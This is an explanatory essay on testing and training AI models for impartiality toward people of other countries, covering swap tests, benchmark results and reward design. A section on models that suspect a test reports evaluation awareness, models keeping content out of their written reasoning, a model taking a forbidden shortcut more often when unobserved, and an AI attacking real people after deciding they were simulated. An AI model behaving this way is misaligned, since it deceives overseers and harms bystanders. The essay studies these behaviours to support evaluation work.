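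To test for national bias, the researchers put the user's country in the system prompt and the other party's nationality in the request, then swapped the two. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no significant help. The table shows how often models refused when no nationality was given, and how the odds of refusal changed depending on whether the American was the user or the other party.

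| Type of request | Refusals with no nationality given | Odds of refusal with an American as the other party, divided by the odds with an American as the user |
|---|---|---|
| User gains, nobody loses | 3.1% | 1.15 |
| Other party loses, user gains nothing | 14.5% | 0.79 |
| User takes power from other party | 23.6% | 0.84 |
| Control | 20.3% | No detectable difference |

A figure below 1 means the models were more willing to help a foreigner reduce an American's power than to help an American reduce a foreigner's. When nobody lost anything, the models slightly favoured American users.

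Refusal rates differed only slightly, by at most 1.7 percentage points, when Martorell and colleagues swapped the United States with China, or American allies with Chinese ones. Swapping two neutral countries produced no bias beyond chance. The bias ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models, although the researchers had expected models to favour their developers' countries.

Exchanging both countries at once mixes differences in how much models help the user with differences in how much they protect the other party, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each party's country separately. The apparent bias against the United States came mostly from models protecting Americans least when they stood to lose power. Models also refused more often when the user came from China or one of its allies, and when the other party did. In the control requests these two effects cancelled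 out, so exchanging the countries alone would not have shown that models gave Chinese users less help.

It's unclear why a Chinese nationality in either role leads to more refusals. Models may be more cautious whenever China comes up. The countries aligned with China in this test are poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than those aligned with the United States, and a model might be responding to any of those differences.

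The size of the group that would lose power affected refusals far more than nationality did. When no nationality was given, models refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. This is mildly encouraging for the cocoa growers, since a tariff on their main export would affect much of their country.

However, none of the requests in PowerBench is much like the official's. The users want power for themselves rather than for a country, and their requests don't specify a method, so the test can't show whether a model would find captive suppliers for one government but not for another. PowerBench also tested the models with their reasoning turned off and looked at only one reply to each request.

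Counting refusals can also miss unequal help. If a model drafted a careful tariff schedule for an American official and a sloppy one for a Ghanaian official, neither answer would count as a refusal. The Ghanaian official might never find out, because few people see what the model gives someone else.

An older benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tests the advice models give to governments. Its 66,473 questions were made by inserting different countries into 400 foreign policy scenarios. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept the existing border or to occupy the disputed area with troops.

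The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and China's Qwen2 72B, often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Some of the researchers work at CSIS, a Washington think tank that publishes an online dashboard called *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. In one example on the dashboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama model were more likely to recommend escalation to France and Britain than to the other countries shown. A later paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, adds DeepSeek V3. All of these models date from before 2026.

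It is hard to tell which country these models favoured. If a model advises a British official to send troops and a Russian official to wait, the British official hasn't necessarily received better help. People across the border might be worse off if Britain followed the advice, which would suggest unequal care for them. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions often have no objectively correct answer. Some of the difference could also come from the scenarios, which aren't the same for every country because a border dispute has to involve neighbours.

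### What might cause the bias?

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict a large amount of text. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant, often with the help of people who rate its answers. Bias towards a country could come from the text, the raters, a law the developer must follow or a deliberate choice by the developer. The language of the user's question can strengthen or weaken that bias.

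In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) examined whether pre-training or post-training does more to make models favour some countries. They tested seven small models from American, French and Chinese developers, each before and after post-training. They asked the models about fictional incidents involving real countries, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft.

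Each country played both the aggressor and the defender. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the first question and its opponent for the second. For their main results, Bladon and Bent kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually reversed their answers in this way.

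Bias is measured here in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China, which was not clearly different from neutral. Afterwards it scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it.

This is good evidence that post-training can produce a large national bias, but weaker evidence that it usually does. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. With seven models, a split of six to one or wider would occur by chance one time in eight. The models are also small. PowerBench tested larger and mostly newer models and found no sign that their refusals favour the developer's country.

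The comparison also doesn't rule out the training text as a source of bias. Bladon and Bent accept that a model may have biases after pre-training that multiple-choice questions don't detect, so post-training might reveal a slant that came from the text. Haslett and colleagues may have found American-looking values in Chinese models because developers in both countries train on a lot of the same English-language material.

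Despite the paper's title, its experiment can't show whether human raters caused the change. Post-training can also include answers written by staff or by other models, and rules the developer wants its model to follow. To isolate the raters' effect, a developer could train copies of one model identically, except that each copy's answers would be rated by people from a different country.

Chinese law is a plausible cause of the slant CAISI measured, since China's interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold core socialist values. The much higher scores in Chinese fit this explanation, because companies have the most reason to worry about what users in China read. Training on censored Chinese-language text could produce the same pattern, but it probably isn't the whole cause. American models are also trained on Chinese text, though perhaps less of it,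 and they scored much lower than DeepSeek.

Law can't be the whole explanation either. Qwen and Yi both come from Chinese companies, but after post-training Qwen scored +2.91 on China and Yi scored −0.72. Buyl and colleagues also found a division between Chinese models with an international focus and those with a domestic one. The models turn out very differently under the same government, so each company seems to have considerable room to decide how its model talks about China.

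The effect of the user's language varies by model. France's Mistral scored −1.46 on France in English and +0.45 in French, but the English score is unreliable because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers. When Bladon and Bent switched their prompts from English to Chinese, five of the seven models with post-training moved towards China and two moved away. On average, the shift was not clearly larger than in the versions without post-training. The 2026 audit of judgments about countries found similar patterns in English, Russian and Chinese.

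Language can also affect how much help a user gets. In PowerBench, individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others, but which languages those were varied by model, so the average refusal rates were similar. A Hindi speaker may get less help than an English speaker from one model and more from another. The differences also appeared in requests that weren't about power, so they may have more to do with how well each model's safety training works in a language than with its view of a country.

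Deliberate tuning is the hardest cause to establish from outside. Arctotherium found that Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued people of different races and sexes roughly equally, and believes that its developer, xAI, intended this. That is a guess based on the model's answers, and it concerns race and sex rather than nationality. If xAI did intend it, developers can also use tuning to reduce a bias. If one company deliberately tuned its model to favour a country and another company's raters happened to favour the same country, the two models could give identical answers. Only the companies' training records could show which bias was deliberate.

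## How can impartiality toward non-users be tested?

Outsiders can't see a company's training records, but they can test whether its model treats two countries differently and measure how much its answers would harm people abroad. A good test needs to do both, because a model can treat every country alike and still do a lot of harm.

### Writing the pairs

In a swap test, a model gets two prompts that are identical except that two countries have changed places. For example, a Chilean official asks for a profile of Peru's fishing delegates in one prompt, and a Peruvian official asks for the same profile of Chile's delegates in the other. The model sees each prompt in a separate conversation, so it can't compare them.

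The tasks should vary in how much harm they could do. The test would find no difference if every task were as innocent as a study of cocoa prices, because the model would help everyone, or if every task were as bad as planning a famine, because the model would refuse everyone. Most of the pairs should therefore use tasks from the middle of the range, such as questions about the delegates' debts.

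Some requests stop making sense when the countries are swapped. If Ghana and the United States changed places in the cocoa case, Ghana would be taxing American cocoa, but the United States grows almost none. One solution is to invent the dispute and attach a fact sheet giving each country's income, main exports and other customers. The tester can then write one version about "Country P" and "Country Q" and two with real names, swapping the names between them. The unnamed version shows how the model responds to the facts alone, and the other two show how the real names change its response. The names should suit the facts in both versions, so Ghana and Ivory Coast would work better than Ghana and Switzerland. Rewriting real history is riskier because a model may reject the altered account, as often happened when Salnikov and colleagues swapped the countries' labels.

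The tester also has to decide how to tell the model the user's nationality. PowerBench gives the user's country in the system prompt, but Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that this may convey the user's location as well as their nationality. Adding a few prompts in which the two differ, such as one from a Peruvian working in Santiago, could separate their effects.

Tests should vary language separately from nationality. PowerBench has requests in eight languages and requests that specify nationalities, but the ones with nationalities are all in English, so it can't show whether a model treats a Chinese user differently when that user writes in Chinese. A fuller test would send each pair in several languages. Native speakers would check the translations, because some ordinary words favor one country's position. For example, the South China Sea is called the East Sea in Vietnamese. Only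 AI assistants checked the translations in PowerBench.

Even a carefully written swap can hide two biases that cancel out, as happened in PowerBench's control requests. Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests, but the rate rises by 10 percentage points if the user is from country B and by another 10 if the people who would lose are from B. It then refuses 30% of the time whether A asks for something at B's expense or B asks for something at A's. Adding a third country, C, reveals both biases. When C's officials ask, the model refuses 20% of requests that would hurt A and 30% of those that would hurt B, so it treats harm to the two populations unequally. When C would be hurt, it refuses 20% of A's requests and 30% of B's, so it serves the two countries' users unequally.

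### The service gap and what it misses

The service gap is the difference in compliance when the countries change places:

*G* = *C*(A asks, B loses) − *C*(B asks, A loses)

Here *C* is the share of requests the model carries out. A gap of zero means the model helps each country against the other equally often, and a negative gap means it helps B more often.

The figures below are invented for a case in which each completed request leaves people in the other country 5 units worse off and the model gets equal numbers of requests from each side.

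| Model | Complies when A asks | Complies when B asks | Service gap | Average harm to non-users per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 4.5 units |
| Y | 20% | 30% | −10 points | 1.25 units |
| Z | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 units |

Model X passes the swap test and does more than three times as much harm as model Y, which fails it. A company that published only the service gap could truthfully call X unbiased. Y still has a fault worth fixing, because it helps B against A more often than A against B. But people in both countries are safer with Y, at least if their governments can't easily get the same help elsewhere.

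Model Z has no gap and does no harm because it refuses everything. The test therefore also needs harmless requests, such as the flood forecast, and requests for help with fair competition, such as the bid for the battery plant, all of which Z would fail. A tester who recorded only harm would give Z the best score and might encourage companies to build assistants that nobody could use.

### Scoring help and harm separately

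Compliance is a crude measure of how much a model helps, because compliant answers can differ in quality. A better test would score how well each answer does the task and check whether the model discloses anything it left out.

The harm score should estimate how much worse off non-users would be if the user acted on the answer than if the assistant had not been involved. A fact sheet can let graders calculate some of this harm. In the earlier tariff example, sellers with plenty of other customers bore 20% of a small duty and captive sellers bore 75%. Suppose two models each draft a schedule that raises $100 million. If one model taxes only captive sellers, foreigners bear about $75 million. If the other raises half the money from each group, they bear about $47.5 million. Graders could work out these amounts from the schedules without judging how fair each one sounds.

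The unit graders use to measure losses also matters. In dollars, ruining a poor grower counts for less than mildly disappointing a rich processor. Months of household income would come closer to giving equal weight to equal interests, though no single unit covers lost wages, exposed medical records and deceived voters. Reporting those separately would be more honest than adding them up.

A third score should record whether the answer tells the user about losses abroad, because a model could draft both schedules equally well and still take unequal care in reporting those losses.

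### Who should grade the answers?

Large tests now mostly use other language models as graders, because human graders are slow and expensive. PowerBench collected 495,936 responses, and a single Chinese model, deepseek-v4-flash, judged them all. To check its judgments, people labelled 60 English transcripts, and the model agreed with the majority label on 88% of them. A small American model, gpt-5.4-nano, also agreed fairly well with deepseek-v4-flash in every language.

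Agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are right. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders agreed in only 85% of cases. But models trained on similar text could share a national slant, and they would then agree on a biased score.

Graders can also interpret the same instructions differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful but didn't engage with the request. In the tariff test, a grader could make the same mistake by giving full marks to a polite essay on trade when the official had asked for a schedule.

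A test of national bias should therefore use human and model graders from several countries, including ones with no stake in the dispute, and publish each group's scores. The tester could replace the countries' names with P and Q before grading, so graders couldn't favour either. The tester could also show some graders the same answer with the countries' names swapped. If Indian graders rated the same loss as more severe when Indians suffered it than when Pakistanis did, the difference would measure the graders' own bias.

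### How many pairs are enough?

Models often answer the same prompt differently on different days, so a few mismatched pairs prove little. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, ignores pairs in which the model helped both sides or neither. It asks whether the remaining pairs favour one country more than chance would explain. If *b* pairs favour A and *c* favour B, the result counts as significant at the 5% level when the following figure is above 1.96 or below −1.96:

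*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Suppose 15% of pairs get different outcomes and the true service gap is 5 points, so that 10% of pairs favour A and 5% favour B. With *n* pairs, *z* will be about 0.05*n* / √(0.15*n*) on average. To have an 80% chance of passing 1.96, that average has to be about 0.84 higher, or 2.8. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 pairs.

About 47 of those pairs would favour A and 24 would favour B. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. If 15% of pairs again got different outcomes, it would take about 4,100 pairs to detect a gap of 1.7 points, the largest that PowerBench found between the American and Chinese sides.

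The 470 pairs also have to be reasonably independent. A tester might write 47 scenarios and use each with ten pairs of countries, but a quirk in one scenario would then affect ten results. If results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the tester would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 890.

Failing to find a gap doesn't show that there is none. Suppose 15% of the 470 pairs in a test get different outcomes, and those pairs split evenly between favouring A and favouring B. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would still run from about −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. A company should publish that range, not just report that it found no significant bias.

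The choice of statistic can change how serious a bias looks. Martorell and colleagues divide *b* − *c* by the number of pairs that came out differently, which gives 0.33 in this example. They would also get 0.33 if only three of the 470 pairs came out differently, two for A and one for B. Their figure measures how one-sided the changes are, while the service gap measures how often users would notice them.

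Averages can mislead too. If a model favours Chile over Peru by 10 points and Pakistan over India by 10, the average gap could be −10, 0 or +10, depending on the order in which each pair is listed. Ignoring the signs avoids this, but random variation then makes even a fair model look biased. Martorell and colleagues therefore compare the size of each model's bias with what chance alone would produce.

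### When unequal treatment is right

Suppose country A has invaded country B, and each country's defence ministry asks for help finding weak points in the other's supply lines. A model might reasonably help B and refuse A. If a tester compared only the model's answers to the two requests, the model would appear biased towards B, even though it treated them differently because of the invasion.

The solution is to swap the countries' roles in the story as well. The invented figures below show how often a model helps in each version.

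| | A invaded B | B invaded A |
|---|---|---|
| **A's ministry asks** | 20% | 80% |
| **B's ministry asks** | 80% | 20% |

This model helps the victim 60 points more often than the aggressor, but it treats A and B alike. The service gap should therefore be the difference between cells in which the countries play the same role, such as A as the invader and B as the invader. If the model helped A 40% of the time when A was the invader but still helped B only 20% of the time when B was, the 20-point gap would be evidence of favouritism. Bladon and Bent used a similar reversal in their study of training.

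An assistant that followed Goodin's condition would give an official more help with taxing a rich neighbour than with taxing a poor country that has no other customers. The fact sheet should therefore give the same wealth and dependence to whichever country is taxed. A sanctions law may also forbid a company to serve one of the two users. The tester should report that result separately, because the law explains the refusal but the two users are still served unequally.

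A company could explain away any embarrassing gap by finding a relevant difference after the test. Testers should therefore decide which pairs the model should treat equally before they run it, and publish the list. Reviewers from both countries and from elsewhere should check the list, since governments often disagree about who started a war. If the reviewers can't agree on a pair, testers can report it separately from the main score.

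### Existing tests that could be adapted

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes behavioural evidence, which comes from what models do, from process evidence, which comes from how developers work. A swap test provides behavioural evidence. Several existing tests could supply parts for a swap test, although most were built for other purposes.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against developers' published rules. One model wrote prompts to test each rule, another answered them, and a third judged whether the answers complied. The test covered 16 models from six developers, but the rules came from only three documents, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% compliance with Anthropic's rules, and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 64% with Google's.

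The method tests whether a model does what a document says, so it can't reveal faults in the document. A model could score 100% on rules that never mention foreigners and still ignore foreigners' interests. Ahmed and colleagues also tested models against other companies' rules. A tester could do the same with a rule that no company has adopted, such as "give equal weight to equal losses abroad", and measure how closely each model already follows it.

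The test also shows that judges can apply rules too literally. One OpenAI rule told models to prevent imminent harm but to stick to disclaimers and generic advice. Judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. A judge applying a rule about mentioning foreign losses might similarly reward a stock sentence about "global stakeholders" and penalise a model that drafted a less harmful tariff and explained why.

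*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 specific points. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87% of the time, and the much older GPT-4o passed 72%. There are fewer than three prompts per point on average, so the test gives what Guo and Wolfe call a "low-resolution view". Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case. A swap test could give graders similar notes on which losses abroad matter.

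Anthropic's test of political even-handedness comes closest to a swap test. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and the two prompts in each pair request help from opposing political viewpoints. Graders score whether the model engages equally with both, whether it acknowledges the other side, and whether it refuses. In the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A tester could replace the two viewpoints with two countries and keep most of the method. Instead of scoring whether the model acknowledges the other side, graders could score whether it acknowledges the other country's losses.

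| Test | What it compares | Does it cover nationality? | Does it cover long agent tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerBench | Requests with the countries exchanged | Yes | No |
| SpecEval | Answers with published rules | It has categories for non-Western audiences and low-income countries, but no swap pairs | No |
| Model Spec Evals | Answers with OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's description mentions no such items | Not yet |
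| Anthropic's paired prompts | Opposing political viewpoints | No; it concentrates on US politics | No |

None of the four quantifies the harm an answer would do to people abroad. PowerBench comes closest because it records whether another party would lose power, but not how much.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a separate test of political bias that uses realistic, open-ended conversations. It acknowledges that bias can vary across languages and cultures. The test leaves out answers that rely on web search, but a test of national bias should include them. A model with no slant of its own could still give a slanted answer about a cocoa dispute if most of the pages it found came from the importing country's newspapers.

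### Tests of agents on long tasks

A ministry is likely to give an agent a whole assignment, such as preparing for the fishing talks, and let it work for hours. The agent might search the web, open files and send emails, so graders have to check its actions as well as its final report. A tester could build a simulated ministry and leave a delegate's medical file on the shared drive. The harm score would record whether the agent opened the file, used it or passed it on. The swap would change which country the delegate represents.

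Small differences can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 30 steps to finish a task, and its chance of continuing at each step is 98% when it works for A and 97% when it works for B. If the steps are independent, it finishes about 55% of A's tasks (0.98³⁰) and 40% of B's (0.97³⁰). Officials in B would notice that gap, but a test of single replies would probably miss the one-point difference that causes it.

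Long runs cost more, so testers can afford fewer of them. But they don't always need 470 pairs, because larger gaps can be detected with fewer. If 30% of pairs got different outcomes and the gap was 15 points, about 100 pairs would be enough. A cheaper test of single replies could help choose the tasks and countries most worth running at length.

Testers should also vary who gives the agent its instructions. Agents often pass work to one another, and Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of refusing a power-shifting request roughly doubled when the requester said it was an AI agent. A test with only human users could therefore overstate how much a ministry's agents would help one another.

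### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with a real official. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

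That figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it believed this or changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a figure that comes closer to measuring changes in behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator reviewed each transcript with tools that read the model's internal workings, and a judge model then scored it. By those scores, awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

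*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in safety tests with comparable choices in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved the rate in opposite directions.

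A small experiment on one deliberately tempting task suggests the opposite danger. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, since "agent behaviour" strongly hints at what the test is for.

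A swap test has some protection against this problem, because the service gap may change little if suspicion makes a model equally cautious with both countries. The harm score would still be too low, because the model would do more for a real official than it did in the test. The gap would also be wrong if the model inferred that the test was about fairness and treated both countries alike as a result, or if it was more suspicious of requests from one country. Testers could check for uneven suspicion by comparing how often the model mentions a test to users from each country.

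Testers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal everything. 凤凰网 reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A model might therefore favour a country without its written reasoning showing this.

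An incident at AISI shows why testers shouldn't discard runs in which a model says the situation isn't real. During a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

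The incident also means testers can't just ask a model whether its plan would hurt foreigners. A model might correctly describe what a tariff would do to the growers and then seek out captive suppliers anyway.

The best check would use real requests. A company could take past conversations in which users asked for help against another country, remove personal details, swap the countries and run both versions through the model without acting on either. These prompts would look like ordinary work because they came from real users. But only the company has the conversations, and many officials would object to having theirs reused, especially if an outside auditor could read them. Agencies with classified systems would probably refuse, so this check would be hardest to run where the model could do people abroad the most harm.

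## How can impartiality toward non-users be trained?

No published study appears to have trained a model directly to weigh the interests of non-users in different countries equally. But researchers have trained models to treat people of different races and sexes consistently, and companies have trained models to follow written principles. A developer could combine these methods to correct a model that neglects people abroad. Nobody has shown that this works, so the applications to countries below are proposals.

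### Writing a rule that graders can apply

Two graders could read "treat all of humanity fairly" and give the same tariff memo opposite marks. A more usable rule might have three parts:

- Judge a loss by its size and by how easily people could avoid it, whatever their nationality.
- If a plan would cost a group abroad more than a tenth of its income, say so once and give an estimate.
- Don't aim the costs of a plan at the people least able to avoid them.

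Graders can check the last two parts against a fact sheet, but they can check the first only by comparing answers about different countries. The threshold of a tenth is arbitrary and the developer would have to defend it, but people can at least argue about a number.

The developer should probably give its reasons along with the rule. In the announcement of Claude's current constitution, Anthropic argues that models handle new situations better if they understand why their developer wants a certain behaviour. A model that knew why captive suppliers need protection might apply the same reasoning to a ban on fertiliser exports, which the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic still keeps fixed rules for some especially dangerous requests, because they are more predictable and easier to test.

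### Teaching the rule

In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers so that it learns to give such answers on the first attempt. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principle better, and these choices provide the reward for further training.

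In the cocoa case, the first draft might put the duty on the products whose makers have the fewest other buyers. The critique would be that this breaks the third part of the rule, and the rewrite would spread the duty more widely.

A weakness of this method is that the same model often writes both the draft and the critique. If it overlooks losses in Ghana in the draft, it may overlook them again in the critique, and training would then reinforce the omission. The developer could replace the countries' names with letters before the critique. Invented names would be riskier. When Bladon and Bent tested models on made-up countries, Qwen 2.5 most favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and least favoured the English-sounding Bretherland, which Mistral favoured most.

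Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, trains a model to reason from a written rule before it answers. The developer collects examples of a model reasoning through the rule with the rule in its prompt. The developer then removes the rule from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so the model learns to recall the rule without being shown it. A grader with access to the rule scores the model's further attempts.

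A model can still state the rule correctly but misapply it. Given identical figures for two countries, it might estimate one's loss at 9% of income and the other's at 11%, and so warn the official about only one of them. OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps but isn't a complete solution.

### Adding copies with the countries swapped

Neither method makes the model compare its treatment of two countries. The developer could add a second copy of each training example with the countries swapped, and give both copies equally good answers.

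The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, far too many to cover with carefully written examples. If the examples used only twenty familiar countries, the model might learn to be fair to France and Ghana but not to Laos and Paraguay. The developer should therefore keep some countries and some kinds of request out of training and test the model on them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check. It fine-tuned models, training them further on a small set of examples, to imitate the national personas they had imitated worst, and then looked for side effects on the other personas.

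English examples may not be enough either. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared versions of models with and without safety training. The training made answers less useful, and the loss was consistently larger for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. Speakers of several of these languages also got weaker protection.

### Rewarding quality and penalising the gap

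A developer could also build the comparison into the reward. Suppose *q*₁ is the score of the model's answer when Ghana's official asks how to tax goods from Ivory Coast, and *q*₂ is the score when the countries change places. The reward for the pair could be

*R* = (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2 − *λ*|*q*₁ − *q*₂|

Here *λ* sets how heavily a gap is penalized. The scores have to include harm to non-users, or the model could get full marks for helping each country ruin the other's growers. In this invented example, an answer gets up to 10 points for doing the task well and loses points for harm abroad, and *λ* is 0.4.

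| What the model does | Score when Ghana asks | Score when Ivory Coast asks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a harsh schedule for both | 9 − 7 = 2 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 2 |
| Drafts a gentler schedule for both | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 5 |
| Drafts a gentler schedule for Ghana and refuses Ivory Coast | 7 − 2 = 5 | 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |
| Refuses both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training would push the model towards the gentler schedule for both countries. Refusing both requests would close the gap but score zero. If the requests were for a plan to cause a famine, the harm would far outweigh the points for completing the task, so refusing both would score highest, as it should.

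The formula equals (½ − *λ*) times the higher score plus (½ + *λ*) times the lower one. If *λ* is above ½, the higher score has a negative weight, so the model can increase its reward by making its better answer worse. Suppose *λ* is 1 and the answers score 9 and 5. The reward is 7 − 4 = 3, but if the model worsens the better answer so that both score 5, the reward rises to 5. Keeping *λ* below ½ removes this incentive.

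A company embarrassed by a published gap might still choose a high penalty and accept more refusals. Those refusals could spread well beyond its own chatbot. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that when an underlying model refuses to criticise governments, every product built on it may inherit the restriction.

Very different answers can also get the same score. An expert schedule that does great harm (9 − 7) and a poor one that does none (2 − 0) both score 2, so the gap between them is zero. The developer could avoid this by penalising gaps in the task score and the harm score separately.

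The same problem can arise with other measures. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a small Llama model to give more consistent job and investment advice when only the wording or the person's gender changed. Their rewards used entropy, a measure of how much information an answer carries, but two tariff schedules could carry the same amount of information and tax entirely different people.

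### What happened with race and gender

The closest published experiment is by Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male. They started with a small model they had fine-tuned on conversations that didn't mention people, which made it even-handed but not very helpful.

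They then trained it with a common method that samples several answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This training made the answers more helpful but also made the model treat the groups less equally.

The reward model was part of the cause. It scored answers slightly higher when they were written for the group named in the prompt, which taught the model to tailor its answers to each group. The reward model also tended to score an identical answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man, but that alone does no damage, because the method compares only answers to the same prompt.

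A reward model could do the same with countries. Scoring every answer to a Ghanaian official half a point lower would not affect ordinary training. But if the reward model scored bold advice higher for American officials and cautious advice higher for Ghanaian ones, the assistant would learn to advise Americans boldly and Ghanaians cautiously.

The gap penalty compares scores across prompts, so the half-point difference would distort it. Demir and colleagues solved this by swapping the words for race or gender in one answer and scoring both versions under the same prompt. Of the four penalties they tried, the one based on these swaps got the best ratings for open-ended answers, and the model stayed about as helpful as with ordinary training.

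All four only slowed the growth of bias, however. Doubling the strength of the best penalty narrowed the gap on one benchmark but lowered the quality of the answers. Another penalty, which made the model's word choices similar for both groups, did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in open-ended writing. A developer that relied on multiple-choice questions about countries could likewise miss bias that appears in open-ended writing.

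Countries would also be harder to swap than genders, because an answer about Ghana may mention its currency, ports and trade treaties, all of which would have to change. For genders, the researchers only needed a fixed list of words such as "she" and "he". The fact sheets described earlier would help, because the tester decides which of these details exist. It is also unclear how well the results would carry over to leading assistants, which are far larger than the 4-billion-parameter model in the experiment.

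### When the answers should differ

If the developer penalised every gap between the help the model gives each side, the model could learn to ignore who had attacked whom and help an invader and its victim equally.

Demir and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by labelling each pair by whether the group should change the answer. In 1,737 pairs it should not, and in 379 it should, as when someone asks for notable female filmmakers. In the other 466, either approach was acceptable. When they trained on all three kinds but applied the penalties only to the first, the model still answered well when the group mattered. For countries, the first kind would include two tariff requests with the same fact sheet, and the second would include requests from an invader and its victim. The third would include a briefing that could reasonably mention or omit two countries' colonial history.

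Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, go further and argue that it is unrealistic to assume all countries are alike. They define bias as the gap between a country's actual conduct and a model's view of it, and measure it against UN Security Council voting records. In one test, they gave models resolutions that had passed and asked which permanent member would most likely have vetoed them. The answers concentrated on Russia, although no permanent member had voted against any of the resolutions. Choi and colleagues count this as bias, though it might be a reasonable guess, since Russia often uses its veto.

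Their standard suits questions about what governments do, but not questions about how much a person's loss matters. A government's record may be a good reason to refuse to help its defence ministry, but a farmer who loses half her income is harmed just as much if her government votes badly at the UN. The training labels should therefore let a government's conduct change what the model helps with, but not reduce the weight the model gives to harm to that country's people.

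### Who supplies the judgments?

Someone has to write the rule, label the pairs and decide how serious each harm is. Company staff do much of this work, along with paid raters and other models. OpenAI has also asked the public for input.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree and ranked four possible answers to each prompt.

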